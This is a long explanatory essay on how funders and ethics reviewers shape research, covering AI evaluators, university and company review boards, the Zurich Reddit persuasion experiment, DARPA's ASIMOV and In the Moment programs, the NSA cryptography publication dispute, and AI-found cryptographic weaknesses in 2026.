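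Epoch AI's FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing models, also shows what can go wrong when a company pays. OpenAI funded it, but the public learned this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced an impressive score. OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, although Epoch AI said the company had promised not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying. Epoch AI admitted it should have been more open, and kept a separate set of problems that OpenAI could not see. There is no public evidence that OpenAI cheated, but the secrecy made its score harder to trust.

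Donors also influence which failures researchers test for. People who fear that AI could cause a catastrophe pay METR to look for signs of one. Tests for more ordinary faults may attract less attention. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained to Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and don't measure, for instance, how often a model writes insecure software. A university with a public grant could fill some of these gaps if the company lets the university keep its account.

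Governments can fund evaluators without money from companies or donors. The UK's institute began with £100 million from the government in 2023, and it can keep testing a model even if its findings annoy the developer, as long as it still has access. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence does similar work. It is supposed to be an independent division, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House has favored letting the industry police itself. A publicly funded evaluator may therefore be independent of the companies but still hesitate to publish a result that contradicts government policy.

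## Ethics review in universities, companies and DARPA programs

Outside evaluators such as METR mostly examine models that already exist. Ethics reviewers can start earlier, before a researcher recruits volunteers or spends a grant, while the plan is still easy to change. Universities, companies and DARPA all use such reviewers, but the reviewers differ in what they may consider and in their power to stop a project.

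### What university boards may consider

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human subjects at institutions bound by US federal rules. Congress required these boards in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors had secretly left men with syphilis untreated. About 20 federal departments and agencies, including NSF and the Pentagon, now share one regulation, known as the Common Rule. A university experiment on volunteers therefore needs much the same approval whichever of them pays for it.

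A board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The members check that the risks to subjects are reasonable, that subjects can give informed consent, and that researchers protect subjects' privacy. The board can demand changes to a study, reject it, or suspend it if it is going wrong. A dean or university president cannot approve a study that the board has rejected.

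Most AI research never reaches an institutional review board because it has no human subjects as the Common Rule defines them. The definition covers living people whom researchers interact with or whose identifiable private information they use. A team that designs a faster training method or builds a program to find software flaws usually does neither.

Even when a study has human subjects, the Common Rule bars the ethics board from counting the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks. Suppose a university team asks volunteers to argue about politics with a chatbot, to learn which arguments change their minds. The board would ask whether the volunteers had consented and whether the conversations might distress them. It could not reject the study on the grounds that a government might later use the findings for propaganda.

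This limit is reasonable. A board that could weigh political consequences might block research on policing or immigration because its members disliked the likely conclusions. Board members also know more about consent forms than about propaganda. But usually nobody else at the university is responsible for weighing such consequences either. Some federal biology grants carry biosafety conditions, but AI grants rarely have an equivalent. NSF judges proposals on their "broader impacts", but this criterion mainly covers potential benefits to society.

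### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

Review can also fail at the narrower task of protecting the people in a study. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested whether AI could change people's opinions on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models without disclosing this. Some comments used invented identities, including those of a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

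For some comments, another model first guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so the reply could appeal to that person. The researchers falsely wrote in their instructions to the model that the users had consented. They reported in a draft paper that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as human ones.

A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024. It told the researchers that the study would be exceptionally challenging and advised them to justify their method better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers ignored at least the last piece of advice by posting undisclosed AI comments, which the forum's rules banned. The committee's opinions on such studies were only recommendations. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also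 switched from general arguments to personalized ones without going back to the committee.

The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, after finishing it, and the moderators told the forum's members in April. The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was too important to leave unstudied and that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first saw no reason to prevent publication, because it considered the risks minimal and the findings important. After a public outcry, the researchers decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly.

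The researchers' best argument was that they needed secrecy, because people may react differently if they know they are debating a machine. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with posts from the same forum without experimenting on its members. OpenAI had its models write replies in private and paid raters to judge them. This method is a weaker measure of whether people actually change their minds, but it doesn't deceive forum members.

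Binding rules would have helped, though perhaps not enough. Under the Common Rule, researchers need their board's approval before changing a study, so the switch to personalized arguments would have been a clear violation. But an American board may waive consent if the risk is minimal and the study would be impracticable without the waiver. A board that agreed with Zurich's view of the risk might have approved the original plan.

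### Stanford's condition on grant money

In 2020 Stanford began reviewing research for consequences that IRBs must leave out of their own reviews. Its Ethics and Society Review covers grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI, and researchers must complete it before they receive the money.

Applicants submit a short statement with their proposal. They describe the project's main risks to society, particular groups and the wider world. For each risk, they give a principle for reducing it and explain how they will apply that principle. The institute first selects the proposals it wants to fund based on scientific merit. A panel of professors from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and sociology then reads the statements for those proposals. The panel can approve a statement, suggest changes or ask the researchers to discuss it further.

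Suppose a team wants to predict which patients will miss hospital appointments. A hospital could use the predictions to send reminders, or to double-book patients who cannot afford transport. The panel might ask the team to involve patients in the design and to test whether the program treats poorer people worse. An IRB would focus more on whether the team had permission to use the medical records.

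Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who designed the process, published an evaluation of its first year in 2021. The panel reviewed 41 proposals. The issues it raised most often were harm to minority groups, the need to involve more of the people affected, dual use and unrepresentative data. It asked for further discussion on fewer than half of the proposals and eventually supported all 41.

In a survey of 26 researchers, all were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced the design of their project. With so few respondents, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The respondents had also just applied to the institute for money and might do so again, so they may have had a reason to answer favorably.

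It is harder to say whether the changes prevented any harm. The panel may have approved every proposal because it was too lenient, or because researchers fixed the problems to get the money. In the second case, the process would have worked as it should, since the threat of losing a grant was enough to get the problems fixed.

Other Stanford grant programs later adopted the review. But the university can impose this condition only on money it controls. A professor who dislikes the panel's advice can seek funding for the same project from a federal agency or a company without telling the panel.

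### What NeurIPS asks of authors

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), a leading AI conference, can set requirements for researchers regardless of who funds them. In 2020 it began requiring every paper to include a statement of the work's broader impact, covering ethical aspects and future consequences for society.

Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues examined a sample of the 2020 statements and found that authors varied widely in how specific they were and how much uncertainty they admitted. Some described concrete harms, while others wrote about benefits in general terms. Carolyn Ashurst and colleagues collected the statements from all the accepted papers and compared them by subject and type of employer. They found that engagement was uneven and that theorists were more likely to decide the question did not apply to them. Theorists may often be right about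 this, but deciding so is also the easiest way to avoid working through the question.

NeurIPS introduced ethics review in the same year. Of more than 9,000 submissions, only 13 papers, all with strong technical reviews, went to ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four because of ethical concerns and accepted seven on condition of changes, such as removing a problematic data set or discussing the risks more clearly.

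In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the compulsory statement with checklist questions. Under the 2025 rules, the conference rejects any paper without a completed checklist. Authors must answer whether they discussed possible harms, whether they have safeguards for releasing risky data or models, and whether they obtained IRB approval where they needed it. They may answer "no" if they explain why. Under the guidelines, they should mention harms that follow fairly directly from their work. For example, someone who invents a general training method need not mention that it could help people make deepfakes faster.

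Technical reviewers can flag a paper for ethics review, and the authors can respond to the ethics reviewers' comments. Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but in extreme cases the conference's program chairs can reject one on ethical grounds, however good the science is.

Conferences review research after researchers have spent the money, finished the experiments and often posted the paper and code online. The checklist is therefore most useful if researchers think about it when they start a project. Neither set of findings about the 2020 statements shows how often that happens.

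### Experiments on a company's own users

A company that pays for its own experiments on customers usually has no legal duty to get IRB approval. For a week in January 2012, Facebook changed the feeds of about 689,000 users, showing some of them fewer cheerful posts and others fewer gloomy ones. The users' own posts then became very slightly gloomier or more cheerful, respectively. Cornell University's IRB decided that it did not have to review the work because the university's researchers had only analyzed data that Facebook collected. After the study was published in 2014, the journal's editors expressed concern about consent but noted that Facebook, as a private company, had not been obliged to follow the Common Rule.

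*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) says that journals "routinely waive IRB approval as a requirement for industry-produced research". It cites published experiments that tried to alter emotions, voting and the posts people saw, but does not count how many papers journals exempted or refused. This handful of cases shows that prominent journals make such exceptions, but not that they do so routinely.

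The exception is a scientific problem as well as an ethical one, because independent researchers cannot check a company's result by repeating an experiment that a university board would forbid. Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to require approval from an independent board for all research on human subjects. Combined with public registration of each study, this would also show how much company research goes unpublished. Companies could still run experiments without approval and keep the results to themselves, so the rule would mainly affect researchers who want the prestige of publishing in a journal.

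### Company boards and their power to stop a project

Several companies set up their own reviews. After the 2014 controversy, Facebook created a research review in which managers could pass difficult proposals to a group of employees with expertise in areas such as law, policy and research. Microsoft's research division has its own IRB. Other company bodies review products, so they can consider the effects on society that a university IRB must ignore.

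Some of these bodies have stopped profitable work. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had wanted to help a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to. A committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project in 2020 because the system might repeat past discrimination by race and sex, and Google turned the client down. The vote was probably more effective because the managers on the committee had authority in the business.

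Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, appointed a board of outside experts. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed. In May 2022 most of the board's members voted against a limited trial of Taser-armed drones for police. Days after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a plan to put such drones in schools anyway. Nine of the 12 board members resigned, and Axon paused the project. The board had no veto, but its members were independent, so they could embarrass the company in a way that few employees could risk.

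Google announced an outside ethics council in March 2019 and dissolved it just over a week later, after employees protested against one member's political views.

Companies also closed or moved many of their internal teams when the race to sell AI products began:

- Twitter laid off nearly all of its team on machine-learning ethics in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought the company.
- Microsoft had about 30 people on its ethics and society team in 2020. According to the newsletter Platformer, it moved most of them elsewhere in 2022 and laid off the remaining seven in early 2023. It kept its separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets company rules.
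- Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to work on generative AI products.
- Google split up its Responsible Innovation team around the start of 2024, as Wired reported. The team had reviewed more than 500 projects in the previous year, including the Bard chatbot.

Most of these teams advised engineers or reviewed products and were not formal boards. Companies often defended the moves by saying that ethics staff work better inside product teams. This is partly right, because an engineer is more likely to listen to a close colleague than to a distant committee. But the ethics specialist then reports to a manager who wants to launch the product, and may have nobody else to appeal to if the two disagree.

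The rush to release products was probably a more important reason for the cuts than money, since Microsoft, Meta and Google remained very profitable. Platformer described a recording in which a Microsoft executive told the ethics team that the company's leaders were pressing to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. Companies can most easily ignore a review team when they are hurrying to release something new, which is also when its advice would be most useful.

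### Advisers inside DARPA programs

DARPA calls its ethics work ELSI, for ethical, legal and societal implications, a name it took from the US genome program. It usually pays advisers to work alongside the researchers on a particular program. DARPA's *Taking a deeper dive into ELSI implications of new technologies and capabilities* (2024) gives three examples: a program to control and reverse gene editing, another to distinguish threats from bystanders in cities, and In the Moment, which concerns decisions about wounded people.

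These programs were a small part of DARPA's work. In *Discussing ethical, legal, and societal implication considerations* (2024), DARPA reported that it averages 50 new programs a year and discussed what it would mean to include ethical, legal, and societal implications (ELSI) more formally in all of them. It hired Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, as its first ELSI visiting scholar to develop a process for doing so.

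Stefanie Tompkins, DARPA's director at the time, wanted programs to produce information that policymakers could use. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA moves to mitigate possible unintended consequences of AI* (2024), she recalled that the builders of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, had foreseen online games but not social media. She worried that without better information, governments either accept a technology or ban it. Her aim is sensible because other people will use what DARPA invents, but it doesn't settle who should decide if an adviser thinks DARPA should stop.

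### ASIMOV and the measurement of military ethics

ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is an unusual DARPA program because its research is about ethics, and its advisers also consider ethics. DARPA wants a test that measures how hard an ethical situation is and how well an autonomous weapon would handle it. The program does not build weapons. The New Republic reported that DARPA's budget request included $5 million for ASIMOV in 2024 and $22 million in 2025.

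The test starts from the Pentagon's five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Research teams break these down into things they can observe in a simulation, such as whether the weapon avoids forbidden targets, estimates harm to civilians and can break off an attack. They then make the simulated scenes harder, for instance by having communications fail or the enemy hide close to civilians. Finally, the weapon receives a readiness level for each principle.

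DARPA's 2024 solicitation for bidders, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program*, set out two 12-month phases and three measures of success.

| Measure | What it counts | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The share of situations that the test can score | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | How often small changes to a scene leave the score the same | 68% | 95% |
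| Compactness | How far the team can reduce the number of inputs and keep 90% of the coverage | None | Not yet set |

For example, if a team varies a scene slightly 50 times and gets the same scores 30 times, repeatability is 60%. A test that needs 100 inputs at first and later only 40 has a compactness of 2.5.

A test could do well on all three measures and still be morally wrong. If its designers underestimated how much a commander should risk to spare civilians, the same error would appear in almost every scene. Someone has to define a good score before the simulation starts, and DARPA gives great weight to military values, especially obedience to the commander's intent. The program therefore needs advisers who can question those values as well as help measure them.

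DARPA planned for ethics review by an ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) group. The group is supposed to bring in views from beyond military values, advise the research teams, judge whether simulated scenes make ethical sense to a person, and review how the weapons' software behaves in each round of tests. It is also supposed to help define compactness.

But DARPA promised only to review the group's input, so the advice isn't binding. A separate government team evaluates the tests, and DARPA uses the three measures to decide whether a research team has made enough progress to keep its funding. DARPA judged bidders on scientific merit, relevance to its mission, and realistic costs and schedules, and they did not need to satisfy an ethics panel to win a contract.

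In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven organizations to do the research, including Lockheed Martin, the research center of the weapons maker RTX (formerly Raytheon), and the University of New South Wales. The selection angered some of the philosophers who had hoped to take part. One, from a team that DARPA had rejected, told The New Republic that paying Raytheon to work out the ethics of AI weapons it would also make was like a satirical headline. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School who campaigns for limits on robotic weapons, replied that contractors already decide such questions for their own weapons.

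Asaro doubted the idea of measuring ethics. He argued that people develop a moral character by learning from their mistakes over a lifetime, whereas a machine can practice a game billions of times. Jeremy Davis, a philosopher at the University of Georgia who had also applied, feared that soldiers would excuse a killing by saying the computer told them to do it.

Crootof answered that DARPA was not assuming a computer could capture ethics, and that it would be useful to show more definitively whether it could. T.J. Klausutis, who managed ASIMOV, made a similar case in the December announcement. He did not know whether the project was possible, but thought the stakes were too high not to try.

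This is a good answer to Asaro, because even a clear failure would be worth knowing about before an army relies on such a test. But the program's rules weaken it by favoring teams that conclude ethics can be measured. A team that concludes early that nobody can measure ethics will find it hard to meet a coverage target of 80% and may lose its second year of funding.

DARPA's reply also does not address the conflict of interest. A weapons company has a reason to prefer a test that its products can pass. The government's evaluators and the other six performers reduce this risk, and publication would reduce it further. The same announcement promised that the work would be public and the tools open to everyone, but the solicitation had placed the program under a guide for controlled unclassified information. How much outsiders can check depends on what DARPA restricts.

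### In the Moment and battlefield triage

Triage means deciding which casualties to treat first when medics or supplies are scarce. Experienced medics often disagree about these decisions, so DARPA cannot test triage software against a list of right answers. In its In the Moment program, DARPA instead tries to match the software's decisions to a person's.

The long-term aim of DARPA's solicitation *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022) is software that can make difficult medical decisions without a person approving them. Researchers present difficult cases to trusted medical decision-makers and use their answers to estimate traits such as willingness to take risks. They give an algorithm a similar profile and calculate an alignment score, normally from zero (no match) to one (complete match). They then test whether people would be more willing to hand over decisions to the matched algorithm than to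 an ordinary one.

Trust is easier to measure than good care, and a medic may trust an algorithm because it shares his mistakes. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, Kitware, one of the contractors, describes its own work and gives the second phase's target as raising people's preference for matched algorithms from 60% to 85%. The company also reports that its software earned higher trust ratings in the first phase than the systems Kitware compared it with, but neither measure would show whether more patients survived.

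The program's experiments on people still have to meet the Pentagon's rules for human subjects, and DARPA recommended that the team running them have access to an institutional review board. According to DARPA's *Developing Trustworthy AI to Inform Decisions When Every Moment Counts* (2023), separate advisers on ethical, legal and societal implications come from a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security and from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that works mainly for the government.

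These advisers know military policy well and do not build the algorithms, so they have some independence from the research teams, but they have little from the Pentagon. Besides giving ethical guidance, their contract requires them to recommend how the department could change its policies to make the best use of the technology, and to design a process for certifying triage algorithms. A team with those duties may suggest many good safeguards but would find it awkward to conclude that the military should not use the technology at all.

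DARPA did not state a total budget in the solicitation. It planned to decide after the first phase whether to continue, and tied that decision to the technical evaluations. The advisers can influence the decision, but the solicitation does not give them a vote.

DARPA's In the Moment program is more open than most military work. The agency classed it as basic research, did not expect it to need controlled information, and encouraged open-source software. Kitware has published its decision-making algorithms, so outside researchers can look for problems that the advisers missed.

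### What was still running in 2026

The second phase of In the Moment began in April 2025 and extended the work from medicine to cybersecurity, where a decision may require choosing between keeping a system running and keeping its data secret. In September 2025, DARPA (2025) was answering questions from small companies about further research to support the program. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) described the second phase as current work in January. DARPA's original plan covered 42 months, with the decision to continue at month 21. If the second phase also lasted 21 months, it would end around January 2027.

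There is less evidence on ASIMOV. DARPA's official summary of the program, *ASIMOV*, was still online in January 2026, but it contains nothing about progress or whether DARPA paid for the optional second phase. DARPA had awarded the contracts by December 2024, so a full 24 months would end by about December 2026.

It is also unclear whether DARPA had a third visiting scholar in 2026. After the trial with Crootof, DARPA's job notice *Visiting Scholar* offered a second one-year term starting in December 2024 or January 2025. Tompkins left the agency in January 2025. DARPA still had ethics advisers in at least one AI program, but there is no good evidence that it extended them to most of its work, as it had considered doing in 2024.

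### Timing, independence and power over money

| Reviewers | When they act | Who chooses them | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| University IRB | Before and during a study | The university | The study |
| Stanford's panel | After scientific review, before payment | The university | The grant, until researchers respond |
| NeurIPS ethics reviewers | After the research | The conference | Nothing, though the program chairs can reject a paper |
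| Company board or team | Usually before a launch or sale | The company | Whatever management lets them stop |
| DARPA's ELSI advisers | During the program | DARPA | Nothing by themselves |

DARPA's ethics review is best timed to catch risks that emerge gradually, because its advisers can meet the researchers again as the technology changes. Stanford's panel mostly reviews plans, and NeurIPS reviews finished papers. But DARPA has usually chosen the goal before its advisers start work. They can suggest a better way to test an autonomous weapon, but are much less likely to persuade DARPA to spend the money on something else.

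None of these reviewers is fully independent. Even the professors on Stanford's panel are reviewing their colleagues, though they don't profit from the projects and are hard to fire. An employee on a company's ethics team has much less protection. DARPA's advisers are somewhere in between, since they work for other organizations but depend on DARPA for their current contract and perhaps the next one.

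Stanford's use of grant money would be the easiest part to copy. DARPA already pays for many programs in phases and reviews them before continuing. It could require the ELSI advisers to submit written concerns before each new phase, and the program manager to answer them before DARPA releases more money. DARPA would keep the final decision, so an adviser could not block a weapon that the military believed it needed. In unclassified programs, DARPA could also publish the exchange so that outsiders could see which warnings it had accepted and which it had ignored.

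## The dispute over publishing cryptography research, 1975–1982 and 2026

Cryptography, the study of making and breaking codes, is one of the few fields where funders can be compared directly. An intelligence agency, a civilian science funder, universities and companies have all argued over who may publish the same kind of result, first in the late 1970s and again in 2026.

The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, reads foreign governments' communications and protects American ones, so a new result can help one half of its work and harm the other. A better code protects American banks, but foreign governments can use it too. Discovering a weakness in a code may let the NSA read more foreign messages, but it also exposes American ones until somebody replaces the code.

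### A letter about arms exports

Until the 1970s, the NSA had cryptography largely to itself. According to the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996), the most advanced methods were secret and served mainly soldiers, diplomats and spies. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the principles of public-key encryption, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly over a line that others can tap. According to an internal NSA account cited in Corrigan-Gibbs's (2014) history of the dispute for Stanford's alumni magazine, the agency accepted that Diffie and Hellman had used no secret material but still considered their technique classified.

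In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Hellman's cryptography papers and was about to hold a conference on the subject. Meyer warned that the institute and its authors could be prosecuted under the law on arms exports. He gave only his home address, but *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) recounts that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Inman, the agency's new director, denied that it had tried to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had acted on his own initiative.

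Hellman had already asked NSA staff which subjects he should avoid to prevent a conflict, but they had refused to tell him. He now consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who concluded that publication was legal but that a broad reading of the export law might cover a talk on encryption. As Hellman remembers it, Schwartz added that Stanford would defend him in court but could not pay his fine or go to jail for him.

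Two of Hellman's students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at the conference in October. Schwartz advised against it, because Stanford might find it harder to justify paying a student's legal bills and a long court case would do more damage to a young researcher than to a tenured professor. Instead, the students stood on stage while Hellman gave their talks. The government took no action.

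By then it was probably too late to contain the ideas. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT had devised RSA, a practical form of public-key encryption. They offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and about 7,000 people asked for it.

### Secrecy orders on two inventions

The government had more power over inventors who wanted patents. In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied through an affiliated foundation for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, one of its computer scientists. Six months later the Patent Office used a 1951 law to order Davida to keep the device secret. If he described it to anyone except federal agents, he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The Patent Office didn't tell him why, how long the order would last, or how he could appeal.

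Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler they planned to sell. Both cases caused protests that newspapers reported widely. The government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

A secrecy order could bar an inventor from disclosing work regardless of who had funded it, but a professor who only wanted to publish a paper did not have to show it to the Patent Office. Inman therefore looked for something broader. An NSA panel gave him three options: do nothing, ask Congress for new controls, or persuade companies and academics to cooperate voluntarily. He seems to have tried Congress first, with a bill modeled on the Atomic Energy Act. According to the NSA's history, the bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted fewer Pentagon controls.

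### The quarrel over NSF grants

The NSA could also try to influence research before it began, through the grants that paid for it. In 1975 a researcher with an NSF grant asked whether the NSA alone had the legal right to fund cryptography. NSF's lawyers found no basis for the idea. Two NSA officials visited NSF in May 1977, and a program officer there agreed to send them cryptography proposals for comment. He added that NSF would not accept a recommendation to reject a proposal unless the NSA gave reasons.

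The NSA had already missed a threat once when reviewing proposals. It had approved the NSF grant that Rivest later used to develop RSA because, according to its internal history, the proposal was too general for reviewers to spot the danger. This casts doubt on Whittlestone and Ovadya's suggestion that funders assess misuse at the start of a project. The NSA's reviewers were experts with good reason to be suspicious, yet they did not foresee one of the most important results in their field.

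The NSA looked more closely at the next proposals. In July and August 1980, Inman wrote to NSF about applications from Adleman and Rivest. The NSA had decided that publishing the probable results openly would seriously harm national security, and it proposed that the two men contact it about funding instead. According to the National Research Council, the NSA also offered to take over all funding of unclassified cryptography from NSF, which would have let it review every proposal for secrecy.

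Adleman protested because he feared that the NSA would classify his work if it funded him. Accounts differ on how far the dispute was a struggle between the NSA and the National Science Foundation for control of the field. The White House eventually decided that both agencies would keep funding cryptography.

NSF approved Adleman's grant on December 9, 1980, but with a new condition:

- He had to tell NSF immediately about any results that might need classification.
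- NSF could review those results before he published or shared them.
- He had to wait for the decision, as long as NSF completed the review within 60 days of receiving the material.
- If the government classified the results, he had to help it collect all the related notes and papers.

NSF could not classify research, so it would have passed the material to an agency that could. The clause was milder than DARPA's rule for restricted contracts, since it covered only results that might be secret and set a deadline. But Adleman would have had to recognize a sensitive result himself, and the NSA had refused to tell Hellman what it considered sensitive.

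MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to the wording because it conflicted with the institute's policy on cryptographic research. MIT also considered the wording unnecessary, since the institute already sent its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. MIT was apparently willing to let the agency read its papers but not to wait for permission. It negotiated different wording with NSF, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letter.

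Under pressure from the NSA, a military agency, the civilian NSF made a concession by accepting a review clause that it was unlikely to have proposed on its own. But it kept funding research that the NSA had called dangerous, which would have been difficult for any office inside the Pentagon. According to the NSA's history, Inman got the Office of Naval Research to promise to coordinate its own grants with the NSA.

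### The voluntary review of papers

In 1980 the American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with money from NSF. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group first considered making researchers submit every cryptography paper to the NSA. It rejected this partly because its members had no security clearances and felt unable to judge how much secrecy was necessary, and partly because they expected researchers to cooperate more readily with a voluntary system.

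The group recommended a trial that worked as follows:

1. The NSA consulted the relevant technical societies and decided which subjects to cover.
2. It invited authors to send it their manuscripts when they sent them to a journal.
3. It returned each manuscript promptly and explained, as far as it could, any changes, cuts or delays it wanted.
4. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director appointed two members and the President's science adviser appointed three.

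Authors and journals could decline to take part, or take part and ignore the NSA's advice. The appeal committee gave authors some protection because the NSA's appointees were a minority, but the government, rather than universities, chose all five members.

Davida was the only member of the study group to dissent. In a minority report, he argued against any restraint, partly because basic research is hard to separate from knowledge that people can apply directly to a working system. He feared that a voluntary system would be a first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report to argue for more controls.

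NSF's own advisory committee on mathematics and computing also opposed the plan. The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research* reports that the committee wanted researchers to inform the NSA about their papers without asking for its approval. To stop a paper, the agency would have to take legal action and persuade a court. If researchers asked for approval instead, they would have to decide whether to defy the agency if it refused.

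By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers under the scheme. It judged that two had implications for national security, and it settled both cases with the authors to everyone's satisfaction. Wallerstein warned against copying the scheme elsewhere without care, because cryptography was then a tiny field. A few dozen people, most of whom knew one another, published fewer than 100 papers a year, and the government had an agency that understood them. The record may also make the scheme look more successful than it was, since an author who expected an objection could choose not to submit the paper.

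The NSA had reservations too. It disliked reviewing a paper at the same time as the journal did, because a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might be published before anyone at the agency had understood it.

### How the scheme faded

A 1989 case showed that an NSA request could achieve little once copies of a paper were in circulation. Merkle, by then a researcher at Xerox, had written a paper on cheap, fast encryption. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reported that, according to Xerox executives, the agency had told them it preferred the paper not to appear. The agency said it had no record of reviewing it. Xerox did not publish the paper, but insisted that this was a business decision unrelated to pressure.

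One of Merkle's reviewers passed a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco, who sent it over a network to more than 8,000 sites around the world. Merkle publicly disagreed with the release, but nobody could undo it.

An NSA spokeswoman said at the time that the agency approved about 93% of the papers submitted. If that figure is comparable with the early record, objections had risen from about 4% to 7%. Davida complained that the agency had bullied academics and held back an American encryption industry. The National Research Council, however, wrote in 1996 that the agency had requested only a few changes over the years and that the scheme appeared to have had no lasting chilling effect on academic research.

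Inman remembers the review lasting about ten years before it "fell apart" because people had found so many uses for encryption. In 1996, the National Research Council described it as still in effect. Both accounts could be right if the review formally remained in effect after most authors had stopped using it.

The NSA meanwhile relied more on standards, where it had greater influence. In the 1970s it had asked IBM to shorten the key in the design that became the national Data Encryption Standard. The agency wanted 48 bits, and the two settled on 56. A shorter key leaves an attacker with fewer possibilities to try. Inman later explained that the aim was to protect people and companies from their competitors, but not from a country determined to break the code. In the 1990s the government tried to limit exports of strong encryption and promoted the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device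 that would have let the police obtain the keys. Both efforts failed.

Open cryptography became the basis for online banking, shopping and private messaging. Corrigan-Gibbs wrote in 2014 that RSA secured most encrypted internet traffic. The harm the NSA had predicted was smaller than Inman expected, because foreign users adopted strong encryption slowly. Hellman added that many who did adopt it made mistakes that still let an intelligence agency read their messages. After thieves stole parts of the design of the F-35 fighter jet, Inman said that if he had the decision again, he would instead ask how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to companies.

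### What AI models found in 2026

Most encryption on the internet still depends on a few mathematical problems that computers cannot solve in a reasonable time. In RSA, the problem is finding the prime factors of a very large number, and longer keys use larger numbers. A powerful quantum computer could solve some of these problems, so governments have been moving to post-quantum cryptography, which depends on different mathematics. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the main standards.

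AI companies published their first findings on cryptography quite freely. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos Preview model had, in 60 hours, improved the best known attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, effectively halving the scheme's key strength. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding this improvement. HAWK was still only a candidate for a standard, so publication warned NIST before many people depended on it.

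Google DeepMind published two results in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that the company's agents, working with cryptographers, had made it easier to forge signatures and factor keys in an old version of RSA. Keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure, so anyone still using the short keys already had a replacement available.

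In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected systems and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when.

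The public had first heard rumors in late November, when people speculated online that an AI laboratory had broken RSA with 2048-bit keys, and Germany's cybersecurity agency said it was examining such a claim (Tangermann, 2026, *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*). No public evidence has confirmed the claim.

Part of the excitement came from a new website for the Cryptography Incident Review Group, which twenty-one cryptographers had formed to advise on how to disclose a break and whom to tell. Otto (2026) reported in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that an Anthropic engineer had announced the group but said it was independent of the company. The group hadn't explained how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

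The group's first statement concerned different research. Anthropic had found new results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards, and shown them to several members on November 16, two weeks before the statement appeared. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concluded that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. The members expected others to improve the attack soon but could not tell whether the improvements would ever matter in practice. They advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards.

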